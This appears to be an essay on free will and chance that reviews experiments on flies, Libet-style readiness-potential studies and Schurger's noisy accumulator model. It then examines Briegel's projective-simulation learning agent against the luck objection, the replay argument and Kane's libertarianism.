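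Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, found that learning adds to the differences between genetically identical flies. They raised flies of 88 wild-type strains under matched conditions and tested up to 64 of each strain at once in separate mazes. Half the flies received a mild shock whenever they entered the green arm. These flies spent 23.3 percent of their time there, compared with 29.9 percent for the others. Individual results also varied more, as measured by entropy, in the group that had shocks to learn from. Simulated flies reproduced the pattern best when they could learn from reward and punishment, and small differences at the start of a test could increase the divergence.

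A likely explanation is that a fly's early choices affect what happens to it next, and so what it learns. This makes input harder to separate from internal state. A shock comes from outside, but a fly receives it because it wandered into the green arm. Two flies in identical mazes can therefore receive different inputs over time because of their own behaviour. The flies play a larger part in their own development than the toggling lamp does, though the choice that starts them on different paths may still be an accident.

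Mathejczyk and colleagues mention that biologists have a rapidly growing map of the fly's neural wiring. Someone who simulates a whole fly brain from such a map can restart the simulation from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a real fly. But this would not settle the question about chance, because whether the simulated fly repeated its turns would depend on whether the programmer had included noise.

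### Heisenberg's argument from bacteria to people

Heisenberg set out his argument about free will in a short 2009 essay in *Nature*, which the website Information Philosopher quotes at length. He began with the random turns, or tumbles, of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. A tumble needs no outside stimulus, so Heisenberg counted it as an action rather than a reaction.

He then proposed that the brains of higher animals choose among behaviours in a similar way. An animal rarely has enough time or information to work out the best thing to do, so its brain may wander among possible behaviours, preparing some and dropping others, and assess their likely consequences before one takes effect. Heisenberg admitted that physiologists had hardly studied how this happens. He thought that people, like other animals, start behaviour based on their internal states, and that the debate had focused too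 much on conscious free will.

The analogy between bacteria and brains leaves out a large difference. A bacterium tries a direction by swimming in it, but an animal that assesses consequences beforehand has to represent them somehow. Random tumbling is not evidence that anything represents consequences.

Heisenberg (2007) gave better evidence in an earlier essay, *Naturalisierung der Freiheit aus Sicht der Verhaltensforschung*. Frightened flies in a dark tube run towards the light, but they stop doing so once their wings have been glued together, although they can still walk normally. He infers that the fly's brain represents the purpose of running to the light, which is to fly away.

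Another of his experiments reversed a tethered fly's controls. When the fly tried to turn right, the scene moved as if it had turned left. After about 40 minutes the fly had learned to steer by making the opposite movement, which it could discover only by trial and error. Here the fly varies its behaviour and keeps what serves its goal, which is much closer to control than the spikes in the white drum are. The task does not require a sophisticated mind, though, since a simple controller could do it by reversing its output whenever its error grows.

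In the same essay, Heisenberg says freedom makes sense only if some events have no sufficient cause. None of his experiments support this premise. A deterministic fly could try out movements and keep the successful ones, just as Turing's machine could use the digits of π to choose what to try.

### Why it pays to be unpredictable

Brembs, who worked on the 2007 experiment, puts less weight on physics. He thinks that quantum mechanics has refuted determinism, but that nobody would describe pure quantum chance as freedom. He proposes that free will is a biological trait which animals have to different degrees, based on the ability to behave variably in the same circumstances and to adjust that variability.

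His argument that variability is useful relies on animals that lack it. A fish that senses a pressure change on one side bends into a C and darts the other way. The tentacled snake startles the fish with a rear part of its body, so that the fish darts into the snake's mouth. Earthworms crawl to the surface when they hear a mole digging, and bait collectors bring them up by making a similar sound with wooden poles and metal rods. A bird called the painted redstart frightens flies into jumping and catches them against the bright sky. Cockroaches are harder to exploit because they run away from a puff of air at an angle that a predator cannot predict exactly.

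These examples explain why evolution would favour unpredictable prey. They are weaker evidence of freedom, because a cockroach that chose its escape angle by an internal random process would be just as hard to catch.

The evidence that animals adjust their variability is more relevant. Brembs reports that people and most other animals behave more variably in new situations. Tethered flies normally turn left and right about equally often. If an experimenter heats them with an infrared beam whenever they turn left, they learn to narrow their range of turns. A group of neurons delays this narrowing while the fly is also learning about outside signals, which keeps its behaviour flexible in case conditions change. The sea snail *Aplysia* varies its feeding movements, and training can make them regular.

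Brembs also cites a study of walking flies in which silencing certain neurons deep in the brain removed the surplus of long intervals from their activity. This suggests that particular circuits shape the variability, and that it is not just the sum of errors throughout the nervous system.

The heating experiment does not show that a fly decides to be less variable. The experimenter chooses which turns to punish, and the fly learns from the punishment because it dislikes heat. Unlike the coin in the lamp, though, the fly changes its behavior in response to consequences that matter to it.

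### Three schoolgirls and a proof

In *Free will: emotions and consciousness could contribute*, a letter to *Nature*, the philosopher Etienne Vermeersch (2009) disagrees with Heisenberg about where to look for free will. He imagines a teacher who tells three schoolgirls to believe Pythagoras's theorem because it is correct. The first girl is good at mathematics and checks the proof before she agrees. The second is weak at it and accepts what she hears. The third has average ability but is capricious, and she refuses to believe the theorem, perhaps because of a quantum event in her brain.

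Anyone who knew the girls could predict what the first two would do. If a free decision had to be undetermined, only the capricious girl would have decided freely. Vermeersch thinks she was not free at all, because her decision came from a random event in her brain cells rather than from her. The girl who checked the proof was the freest, because her own abilities and interests determined what she did. The unquestioning girl's decision was free only in a formal sense, because it came from her accepting nature but rested on the teacher's authority.

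This objection is somewhat unfair to Heisenberg, who wanted an animal's options to pass through some kind of assessment. A refusal that came straight from a quantum event would have skipped that step. But the objection does apply to his premise that freedom needs events without sufficient causes. If the mathematical girl's character and the proof were together sufficient to make her agree, the premise counts against her freedom, and it's hard to see what she would gain from a small chance of refusing.

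Brembs writes that nobody blames a person for harm done during an epileptic seizure, and that freedom from outside causes is "a necessary but not a sufficient component of free will". He favours a two-stage model, in which the brain first generates options, partly by chance, and then selects among them according to the agent's reasons, desires and character. He also says that the question now is how much free will we have, rather than whether we have it.

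Vermeersch also accepts that freedom comes in degrees. He says that someone who stops smoking for good reasons is freer than someone who decides to stop and fails. But he and Brembs measure different things. For Vermeersch, a decision is freer the more it depends on a person's long-term needs and rational thinking, and the less it depends on habit, addiction or pressure. Brembs starts from how variably an animal can behave, and he does not say how to combine that variability with the animal's control over it into a single measure of free will.

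Brembs mentions that people practise their golf swing to make it less variable. If more variability meant more free will, practice would make golfers less free, which is hard to believe. He could say instead that free will depends on being able to increase or reduce variability when there is reason to. The practised golfer would then count as free, and so would the girl who checks the proof, even if she would do the same every time. But then control matters more than variability, and the flies that learned to avoid the heat are better evidence for free will than the flies that kept turning in front of a white wall.

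## People asked to move whenever they like

Unlike flies, people can be asked to move whenever they like. In the early 1980s, the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to do this while he recorded electrical activity from their scalps. Like the flies facing a white wall, the volunteers had no external cue for when to move. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) reported in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* that the brain activity leading up to a movement began before the person was aware of wanting to move. Many writers have taken this as evidence against free will.

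### Libet's clock

Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered in 1965 that a slow negative shift in voltage, the readiness potential, precedes movements that people start themselves. Libet wanted to know whether the conscious wish to move comes as early as this shift.

Six students took part, but most of one student's recordings were too weak to use. Each watched a spot of light that circled a screen every 2.56 seconds, like a fast second hand. After one full circle, they flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. The instructions were to "let the urge to act appear on its own at any time", without planning ahead. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. The experimenters aligned the brain recordings to the moment the forearm muscle became active, then averaged them over 40 movements at a time.

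| Event | Average time before muscle activity |
|---|---|
| Build-up starts, in series with some planned movements | 1,025 ms |
| Build-up starts, in most series with only spontaneous movements | about 550 ms |
| Person first feels the urge to move | about 200 ms |
| Person feels that they are moving | about 85 ms |

In the spontaneous series, the build-up therefore began about 350 milliseconds before the urge. In 5 of the 25 series it started much later, about 270 milliseconds before the muscle became active. To check how well participants could read the clock, the experimenters also had them time faint pulses to the skin. Participants placed the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early on average, and correcting for this would make the gap larger.

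Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain "decides" to start a movement, or at least to prepare it, before the person is aware of deciding. They allowed that a person might still consciously veto the movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds, and some participants reported suppressing urges to move. They also allowed that conscious thought might start actions that people deliberate about, which the experiment did not include.

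The decision to veto a movement may also begin unconsciously. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) had people choose, at a signal, whether to press a key quickly or hold back briefly. They found that brain activity before the signal predicted the choice.

This threat to control doesn't depend on determinism, and how serious it is depends on what control requires. If a person must consciously start each movement to control it, the timings count against control. But if control only requires that the person's own goals make the difference to what happens, an unconscious process that carries out those goals would be enough.

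### A noisy signal and a threshold

Libet's inference holds only if the brain has decided, or at least begun to prepare, when the build-up starts. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed instead that activity in the brain's movement system constantly drifts up and down, and that the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. Their model is a leaky accumulator, a running total that keeps losing part of its value. Psychologists already used such models to explain how people make decisions about what they see.

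In each short time step Δt, the total x changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

I is a constant push towards movement, representing the pressure of the task, since participants know they are supposed to move fairly soon. The leak, kx, subtracts a fixed share of x, so it subtracts more when x is high. ξ is a random number drawn at every step from a bell curve centred on zero, and c sets the size of this noise. The noise term includes a square root because independent random steps partly cancel out, so the spread of their sum grows with the square root of time. When x reaches a threshold β, the person moves.

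The values that best fitted people's waiting times were I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and β = 0.298, with c fixed at 0.1. Without noise, the total would level off at I/k = 0.22 and never reach the threshold.

This example of the process uses invented numbers, including the noise values. Suppose the push adds 0.10 per step, the leak removes half of the current total, and the threshold is 0.30.

| Step | Total before | Push | Leak | Noise | Total after |
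|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.06 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | +0.10 | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | +0.10 | −0.07 | +0.11 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.28 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.16 | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.14 | 0.32 |

The person moves at step 5. The total almost reached the threshold at step 3 and then fell back, so a rise like this does not commit the person to moving.

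When researchers line up many such traces at the moment of crossing and average them, a smooth build-up appears before that moment. They keep only stretches that ended in a movement, so every trace ends at the threshold. Each value also depends on the one before it, so the total is usually fairly high just before it crosses. The average therefore climbs gradually even though no single trace has to. On this account, the decision is the crossing, which happens about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report the urge to move.

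Libet and colleagues had considered a random process with a threshold and thought it would not change their conclusion. They argued that something would still have to push the process towards movement when the build-up began, and that this would be the unconscious start of the act. The 2012 model works without such a trigger. Its push towards movement is constant from the beginning of the trial, and the start of the average build-up does not correspond to any event in the brain.

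### Evidence for and against the model

Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people. They fitted the model's settings to the waiting times alone, and the same settings then closely matched the shape of the build-up (r² = 0.96). This is better evidence for the model than if they had fitted it to both.

They also interrupted people at random moments with a click that signalled them to press the button immediately. If the movement system drifts all the time, the fastest responses should come when it already happens to be near the threshold. In the half second before the click, the voltage was indeed more negative for fast responses than for slow ones. Participants could not have been preparing for an unpredictable click, and the experimenters excluded trials in which people said they had been about to move anyway. Fast responses were also no more common late in a trial, so growing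 readiness does not explain the difference. Schurger and colleagues still claim only that the build-up could reflect spontaneous fluctuations.

Single recordings give some further support. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025), the voltage becomes more positive before about a third of button presses. This would be surprising if a fixed sequence of preparation came before every movement, though unrelated brain activity could also hide a small shift in a single recording.

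The most detailed criticism comes from Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*. They point out that the evidence for random fluctuations is only indirect, and that a model without noise during the wait can explain the data in a similar way. In one such model, the total rises in a straight line, and only the slope varies from trial to trial.

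They also argue that the constant push contributes more to the total than the noise does. The fitted values support this, since the push adds 0.55 in five seconds, while the noise adds up to about 0.22 in either direction. When they ran the model 10,000 times, more than half of the movements came within the first five seconds, while the push was still raising the average. So saying that people wait near the threshold for a random nudge is misleading. But the push is the same in every trial, so in this model only the noise can explain why a person moves after four seconds in one trial and after nine in another.

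Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that brain recordings became more alike from trial to trial as a movement approached, and more so when people chose the moment themselves than when they followed an instruction. The original model does not predict this, and reproduced it only if its noise decreased before the movement. The brain may therefore regulate its noise before acting, which is closer to Hills's idea of controlled randomness than to a coin toss.

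*Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) tested whether people notice the build-up. A tone sounded at random moments while participants waited to press a key. They then had to stop any movement and say whether they had been preparing one. The voltage before the tone was about the same whether they answered yes or no. It was more negative only when they failed to stop, presumably because the movement was already under way. Earlier studies had linked the build-up to awareness of preparing to move, perhaps because they had not separated out these failures.

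In simulations, the classic account predicted a clear difference between the "yes" and "no" trials, which the recordings did not show. The best model tried was a noisy accumulator in which people judge their state by whether the total keeps rising after the tone. But any of the models would fit if people based their answers on something unrelated to the build-up. There was some sign of this, because another brain rhythm, low beta, was weaker before "yes" answers. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) replaced the accumulator's original noise with noise that is correlated over time, as noise in real brains is. This later version also did badly, because it predicted a difference between the two kinds of trial.

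The evidence against treating the start of the build-up as an unconscious decision is fairly strong. The evidence that random noise sets the moment of movement is weaker, because the timing data have not ruled out the rival model, in which activity rises in a straight line. In that model, chance acts only at the start of the trial and fixes how long the wait will be, much as Turing's machine would follow a tape prepared in advance.

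### What agreeing to the task settles

If noise does set the moment when a person moves, the instruction and the clock don't fully determine that moment, just as the fly's input doesn't fully determine its behavior. The argument's first premise is then true, but this gives no more reason to call the person free than to call the coin-toss lamp free.

The internal state partly determines when the person moves. In the invented example, a total of 0.28 needs a noise value of only 0.06 to reach the threshold at the next step, while a total of 0.14 needs 0.13. Someone who could read the total would therefore predict the movement better than someone who knew only the instructions. But the total is not a goal or a judgement, and knowing it would not explain why the person prefers this moment to another, a preference the person probably doesn't have.

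One reply is that participants made their choice when they agreed to the task. *The performance of mind* (2026) argues that they had consciously decided to move before the build-up began, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. The input and the plan together do determine much of what participants do. In the 2012 experiment, nobody waited longer than 30 seconds, because everyone understood that they were supposed to move. The model represents this as a push that keeps the total near enough to the threshold for noise to carry it over. Unlike a fly facing a white wall, a person who moves at a moment set by noise is using chance to carry out an instruction.

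This reply moves the question of freedom to the decision to take part, which the experiment did not record. That decision was a response to input, the experimenter's request, and a sceptic will ask what determined that response. The reply also leaves part of Libet's result intact, if his reading of the build-up is right. Participants had agreed to move, but not to move at that moment, and many people would have expected them to choose the moment consciously too.

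The other reply is that we can learn little from arbitrary movements about decisions people make for reasons. Libet chose finger movements because they have no larger meaning, so that nothing outside the person would seem to control them. But this also meant that people had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, which left little for their judgement to contribute.

### Choosing between charities

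In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of decision in the same people. Participants first rated 50 causes, then saw pairs of charities and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In the meaningful trials, the key determined which charity would receive $1,000. In the arbitrary trials, each charity would receive $500 whichever key they pressed.

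The build-up appeared before the arbitrary presses, but was absent or much weaker before the meaningful ones. In the last second before the press, 14 of 18 people showed a significant downward trend in voltage in the arbitrary trials, compared with 5 in the meaningful trials. A separate signal of motor activity was the same in both kinds of trial, so the difference does not seem to come from the hand movement.

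Meaningful decisions took 2.3 seconds on average, compared with 1.0 for arbitrary ones, but the difference in the build-up remained when the experimenters compared each person's faster meaningful decisions with their slower arbitrary ones. Some of the statistical tests could not distinguish a weak build-up from none, so "much weaker" is the safer conclusion. The task also differs from Libet's because people chose which key to press instead of waiting for an urge.

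Maoz and colleagues explain the result with two accumulators. One collects the values that a person places on the options, which drive meaningful decisions. The other collects mostly noise, which drives arbitrary decisions and is mainly what the usual electrode picks up. Their experiment did not test whether consciousness does more in meaningful decisions, and they do not claim that it does.

The behavioural results are at least as relevant to the argument as the recordings. In meaningful trials, people chose the charity they had rated higher 99 percent of the time when the two ratings were far apart and 83 percent of the time when they were close. In arbitrary trials the figures were 54 and 49 percent, roughly what coin tosses would give.

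Suppose the two charities in a pair are equally popular. In the entropy equation, someone who knows only their names is then missing one bit about the choice. Learning the person's ratings reduces this to about 0.08 bits for an easy meaningful choice and 0.66 bits for a hard one, but leaves almost the whole bit in an arbitrary trial. These figures treat everyone as equally consistent, and the remaining uncertainty is not all chance, since a person may have had second thoughts about a rating. The input leaves the choice open in both kinds of trial, but the person's values determine much of it only in the meaningful trials. If free will requires control, the easy meaningful choice is a better example of it than the arbitrary one, although it is also the most predictable.

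Noise may still affect some ordinary actions. Schurger and colleagues mention someone reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee within reach. The person drinks because they want coffee, but a fluctuation may determine whether they reach for it now or half a second later. If they are about equally hungry and thirsty, it may even determine whether they reach for the coffee or a muffin. In such cases chance determines what the person's reasons leave open, and this reduces their control only a little because they would have been content with either result.

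### Why nobody can run a person again

Experiments like Libet's show that the present input does not determine what people do. The same person, with the same instruction and the same clock, moves after a different wait each time. The clock does have some influence, since participants in the 2012 experiment slightly preferred to move when the spot was near the bottom.

A person's whole input history also does not fix their behaviour, because people start with different genes. The experiments do not show this directly, since no two trials have the same history: by the second trial, the person has already done the task once. In the 2012 experiment, people who had waited a long time in one trial tended to wait longer in the next. In the model, nothing carries over between trials, because the simulation resets the total to zero before each one.

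It is harder to test whether a person's history and make-up together fully determine their behaviour. The obvious test would be to give the same person the same life twice. Identical twins share their genes but never all of their experiences, so they can't provide this test. Because nerve cells have known sources of noise, the two lives would very likely differ in small ways, such as when a finger moves. However, this is inferred from how cells work.

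The test is easy to run on a program. A programmer can save the program's complete internal state, let it run, then restore the state and give it the same inputs. The program will do the same thing again unless it draws on a physical source of noise. Schurger's simulation ran in MATLAB, mathematical software that normally uses pseudo-random numbers, so anyone who restarted it with the same seed would get every simulated movement at the same step. A deterministic program can therefore match the human waiting times and build-up, so the match is not evidence for or against the view that the whole earlier state of the world determines human movements.

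This difference between people and programs is mostly in what we can find out about them. Whether a person had the alternatives that libertarians require does not depend on whether anyone can rerun that person, so inventing a way to reset people tomorrow would not change how free their choices are today. Researchers could use the charity experiment to investigate the control that compatibilists require without resetting anyone. It would also be unfair to count a program's repeated behaviour against it while assuming that a person, whom nobody can rerun, would have done something else.

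Resetting can affect control when somebody uses it to get a particular result. Suppose an operator repeatedly restores a program with a new seed until it picks the charity the operator prefers. Every run may follow equally from the program's own goals, but the operator's preference determines which run counts. Nobody can reset a person this way, though an experimenter who keeps asking until the answer changes comes fairly close.

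## A learning agent that uses chance in its deliberation

In Schurger's model of finger movements, noise affects only the timing of a person's action. The physicist Hans Briegel has designed a learning agent in which chance also affects which action the agent takes, and he thinks this gives it a primitive kind of freedom. In *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*, Briegel and De las Cuevas (2011) named the design projective simulation because the agent runs through possible actions in its memory before it takes one.

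### From percept to action

The agent's memory is a network of fragments of experience, connected by links of different strengths. A fragment can be something the agent has perceived, such as an arrow pointing left, or something it can do, such as moving left. Each round has four steps.

1. The agent perceives something, which excites the matching fragment in its memory.
2. That fragment excites another one linked to it, which may excite a third, and so on. Chance determines each step of this random walk, but strong links are more likely than weak ones.
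3. When the walk reaches an action fragment, the agent performs the action.
4. If the action earns a reward, the links that the walk used become stronger.

The probability of going from fragment c to fragment c′ is the strength h of the link between them, divided by the total strength of all links leaving c:

p(c′|c) = h(c,c′) / Σ h(c,c″)

Suppose the arrow fragment has two links, one to "move left" and one to "move right", each with strength 1. At first, the agent moves left half the time. If moving left earns a reward of 1 ten times and the agent forgets nothing, the strengths become 11 and 1, and the probability of moving left rises to 11/12, or about 92 percent.

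The agent can also forget. After each round, the strength of a direct link from a percept to an action changes to

h − γ(h − 1) + λ

where λ is the reward, which only a link that the agent has just used can receive. The forgetting rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and it pulls every link back towards its starting strength of 1. With γ = 0.1, ten rewards in a row raise the strength to about 7.5 and the probability to 88 percent. Ten further rounds without a reward reduce them to about 3.3 and 77 percent.

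Learning makes an agent's behaviour depend less on chance and more on its internal state. Suppose a maker trains half of a batch of agents to move left when they see the arrow and the other half to move right, giving each agent ten rewards, and the agents forget nothing. If we know only that an agent has seen the arrow, our uncertainty about its move is one bit. Knowing its link strengths as well reduces this to about 0.41 bits. The internal state therefore accounts for about 0.59 bits, whereas before training it accounted for none.

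### Reflection before acting

The basic agent performs whichever action its walk reaches first. A more elaborate version checks the action before performing it. Each link from a percept to an action has a tag that records whether the action earned a reward the last time the agent tried it in response to that percept. The agent performs the action if the tag records a reward, and otherwise restarts the walk from the percept. After R attempts, the agent must perform the last action it reached, whatever its tag.

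Suppose only one action is right, its tag is good, and each walk reaches it with probability p. The agent then gets it wrong only if all R walks miss it, so its probability of success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴿ

With p = 11/12 and two attempts, the agent fails once in 144 rounds instead of once in 12. The table shows how the probability of the right action grows if every round so far has earned a reward of 1.

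| Rewards so far | No forgetting | Forgetting rate 0.1 | No forgetting, two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 89% |
| 5 | 86% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 92% | 88% | 99% |

Reflection does not change the link strengths. Only the result of a real action does that.

### Guarding the doors

Briegel and De las Cuevas tested the agent in a simulated game called "invasion". The agent guards a wall with a row of doors. An attacker stands opposite the agent, shows an arrow, disappears, and reappears at the next door to the left or right. The agent earns a reward if it moves to the same door. It can tell the arrows apart but does not at first know what they mean. Briegel and De las Cuevas compare the game to experiments in which tethered flies learn to avoid certain objects.

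The agents began by blocking half the attacks, as random guessing would. Without forgetting, their average success approached 100 percent. Forgetting lowered this limit to about 96 percent for a forgetting rate of 1/50 and 83 percent for a rate of 1/10, according to an approximate formula in the paper. Agents that could make two attempts learned faster and reached a higher limit.

After 250 rounds, the attackers reversed the meaning of the arrows, and forgetful agents adapted sooner. An agent with strengths of 11 and 1 that forgets nothing now makes the right move only once in 12 tries, and it needs about 42 tries on average before the two links are equally strong. By contrast, an agent that always followed its strongest link would keep making the wrong move forever, even if it forgot, because the old link would weaken towards 1 without ever falling below the new one. So the agent needs some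 variation in its behaviour to discover the change.

In another test, the agents learned the meaning of red arrows and then saw blue ones. They learned faster if their memory could link arrows of the same shape, so that a blue arrow sometimes reminded them of a red one. When these links grew too strong, the walk could bounce between the two arrows, and an agent with a time limit often acted too late.

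The last test comes closest to creativity. The attackers began to move diagonally, up and to the right, but the agent could at first move only left, right, up or down. Moving right or up earned a reward of 1, and a diagonal move would have earned 4. The agent first learned to move right or up. Once the links to "right" and "up" had both passed a certain strength, the program merged the two fragments into a new action, "right and up", which the agent later learned was better. No one had trained it to make this move, but Briegel and De las Cuevas had written the rule for merging fragments, including which moves could merge.

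In a simple version of the game, two established learning methods did about as well as this agent. Briegel and De las Cuevas expected other methods to be better at long-term planning, and their own to be better at problems that call for creative action.

### Growing detachment from the surroundings

*On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (Briegel, 2011) describes a gradual escape from outside control. Present stimuli determine what a roundworm does. An animal that can recall something without acting on it immediately depends less on the present, but its past stimuli still determine what it does. Random walks through memory and merged fragments of memories also make the animal less dependent on its past, because it can then act on episodes that never happened.

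Briegel does not think chance is enough. He says that adding it to an ordinary program would only turn the agent from the slave of a deterministic program into "the slave of a random program", a phrase he credits to Sandu Popescu. It matters to him where the chance operates, because random changes to a circuit can destroy its function, while random steps through memory produce variations on behaviour that has already worked. The agent can examine these variations before it tries them.

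The claim about detachment needs some qualification, because learning ties the agent's behaviour more closely to its present input. An untrained agent's move does not depend on which arrow it sees, but after ten rewards for each arrow, the move follows the arrow 11 times in 12. Briegel could reply that the agent is still detached because its memory determines what the arrow leads to. The same is true of a deterministic agent with a memory, so chance only loosens the agent's tie to its past.

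Briegel wants this chance to be real as a matter of principle, though he accepts that the origin of noise usually does not matter in practice. He thinks quantum effects supply real chance in the brain, and says engineers could build them into robots whether or not the brain uses them. People might then be able to build free robots even if their own freedom were an illusion. He does not claim to explain consciousness or conscious choice in humans.

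### Actions that belong to the agent

In 2015, Briegel and the philosopher Thomas Müller used the same agent to argue that agency is possible in an undetermined world. According to *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz 2016), they call it an agent because the memory behind its behaviour comes from its own history of learning. They defend agency that can be attributed to the agent, meaning that some events are its own doing and not just events in which its body plays a part.

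Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, use a cat to illustrate the difference between what an animal does and what merely happens to it. If the cat sheds hair on the carpet, its owner may brush it. If it sits on the keyboard to get attention, the owner may try to teach it not to. The owner treats only the second as something the cat did. Müller and Briegel call the capacity to do things in this sense free agency. They regard it as a precondition of free will, which they take to involve specifically human abilities such as conscious deliberation.

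They list four requirements for a free agent: it must make a causal difference, not be limited to rigid responses, be flexible and able to learn, and act in a way that makes sense for it. A thermostat fails the second requirement, and a lottery machine fails the third. The door-guarding agent meets the first three, at least in a simple form.

The fourth is harder to judge. Müller and Briegel think it is enough if an agent acts on its own considerations and develops them meaningfully over time, but they admit that it is difficult to say what is good for an artefact. A fly that learns to avoid heat dislikes being hot, but the door-guarding agent is rewarded for blocking attackers because its designers chose that goal. If an attacker gets through, the only effect on the agent is that it gets no reward.

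In their 2025 book *Projective Simulation in Action*, Briegel and Müller go further and call indeterminism a key resource for agency in general. According to Schmidtke's *Can a quantum system have agency?* (2025), they also ask whether inanimate systems could literally act.

### If chance settles it, the agent does not

The main difficulty for any view of this kind is the objection from luck. If an action is undetermined, the agent could have acted differently even if everything about it up to that moment, including its memory, goals and efforts, had been the same. So nothing about the agent explains why it did one thing rather than the other. The difference is therefore a matter of chance, and an agent does not control what happens by chance.

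Peter van Inwagen turned this into a thought experiment known as the replay argument. Alice has to choose between telling the truth and lying. Her choice is undetermined, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to its state just before the choice and lets it run again, a thousand times. Sometimes Alice tells the truth and sometimes she lies. As the replays continue, the proportion of truthful outcomes will almost certainly settle at some value. Suppose it settles at about one half. Anyone watching would conclude that the next replay has an even chance of going either way, and that nothing Alice is or wants will decide it. But the original choice was no different from the replays, so it was a matter of chance too. Van Inwagen nevertheless believes in free will and regards it as a mystery.

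A defender of Alice might say that free choices have no fixed probability, so the proportion need not converge. Briegel cannot say this about his agent, because his model gives every step a probability. If someone replays the trained agent's choice 1,200 times, the agent will move left about 1,100 times and right about 100 times, with each count usually within 20 of these figures. The agent's link strengths explain this proportion, but not why it moves left or right in any particular replay.

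The objection is less damaging when the agent moves left. We can explain that move by saying that moving left has worked before, even if this does not rule out moving right. People often explain their own choices this way, for instance by saying they had coffee because they like it, although they also like tea. When the agent moves right, we have no such explanation because moving right has never earned it anything.

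### Chance proposes, judgement selects

One reply keeps chance out of the final decision. In a two-stage model, such as the one Brembs favours, chance helps to produce the options and the agent then uses its judgement to select among them. William James suggested something like this in the nineteenth century. In 1978, Daniel Dennett worked out a version on behalf of libertarians, although he was a compatibilist.

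Briegel says his proposal could be classed as a two-stage model, though he thinks it differs from earlier ones. The basic agent does not really fit, because it performs the first action its walk reaches, without a selection step. The agent that reflects fits better, because its walk produces a candidate action, which the agent then accepts or rejects based on the tag, although calling a tag with two values a judgement is generous.

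In this version, chance has little effect on the result. With link strengths of 11 and 1 and five attempts, the agent would make the wrong move about once in 250,000 replays. Van Inwagen's observer would see the same action almost every time and have no reason to call it luck. But a libertarian who wants the agent to be able to act differently in exactly the same circumstances would not be satisfied. If several actions have good tags, chance selects among them, but all of them are actions that have worked.

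Some luck remains in the first stage, because an agent can only select from the options that come up. Someone may turn down a job because the best reason for taking it never occurred to her. Similarly, an agent cannot consider the diagonal unless its links to "right" and "up" both become strong enough.

A pseudo-random source would serve a two-stage model just as well. Dennett compared a lottery that draws the winning ticket after ticket sales with one that draws it beforehand and keeps it sealed. Buyers have the same chance of winning in both. A libertarian can correctly object that if the proposals come from a fixed list, the agent could never have considered anything else at that moment. But true chance would not give the agent any more control over which proposals come up.

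### Kane's torn decisions

The libertarian philosopher Robert Kane allows chance into the decision itself. In his best-known example, a businesswoman is on her way to an important meeting when she sees an assault in an alley. She believes she should stop and call for help, but she also wants to keep going for the sake of her career. Kane suggests that she is trying to make both choices at once, and that the conflict causes undetermined activity in her brain, so that either effort could fail. Whichever succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

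Kane compares this to an assassin whose arm might twitch because of an undetermined event in his nerves. If he hits his target anyway, he is responsible for the death, even though chance could have made him miss. Kane thinks that most free actions follow from a person's character, but that people are ultimately responsible for their character only if some of the choices that helped form it were undetermined.

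The door-guarding agent comes closest to being torn between two actions when both earn the same reward. Suppose that moving right and moving up each earn 1, the agent has no other moves, and it neither forgets nor merges fragments. At first, it is equally likely to move right or up. If it moves right, the strengths become 2 and 1, so the probability that it moves right again is 2/3. After ten choices, all eleven possible splits between right and up are equally likely. About one agent in eleven will have moved right every time, and such an agent has an 11/12 probability of moving right again.

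This agent's early choices have formed something like a character, and no earlier difference between it and the other agents explains why. Any move it makes has earned a reward or will earn one. But it makes no effort and has nothing at stake. Räz points out that the model does not represent reasons or intentions, and Kane's account depends on both.

The objection from luck also applies to Kane's view. Two businesswomen could have the same character, reasons and efforts, yet one stops and the other walks on. Kane can say that each did what she was trying to do, which is a good answer to the charge that the choice was not hers. It is less clear why the one who stopped deserves more credit than the other.

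Of these replies, only Kane's needs true chance. If the agent generates its random numbers from a seed, the seed determines, before the agent's first choice, which of the eleven splits it will end up with. For Kane, the agent's character would then have come from outside it. True chance would remove this outside influence, but it wouldn't give the agent any more control over which character it acquired.

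### A history that shapes the probabilities

Briegel and Müller reply to the replay argument in three ways. They first say that it treats the action as the result of one toss, when the agent has gone through several steps in its memory. Suppose a blue arrow has links of strength 1 to "left" and to "right" and a link of strength 2 to the red arrow, which leads to "left" 11 times in 12. The agent then moves left with a probability of 1/4 + 1/2 × 11/12, or about 71 percent. Briegel and Müller accept that in simple cases one can combine the steps into a single probability like this, but say that the result leaves out what actually happens in the agent. They describe the process fairly, but this does not answer the objection, because a lamp that tossed ten coins and lit up if most of them landed heads would be no freer than a lamp that tossed one.

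Their second point, that the probabilities are not arbitrary, is better. The probabilities come from what the agent did in the past and how that turned out. A coin in a lamp lands heads half the time whatever happens to the lamp, but the trained agent moves left 11 times in 12 because moving left has blocked attackers. When it moves left again, its history explains the move. The occasional move to the right also comes from the agent's memory, but its history explains only why such moves are rare.

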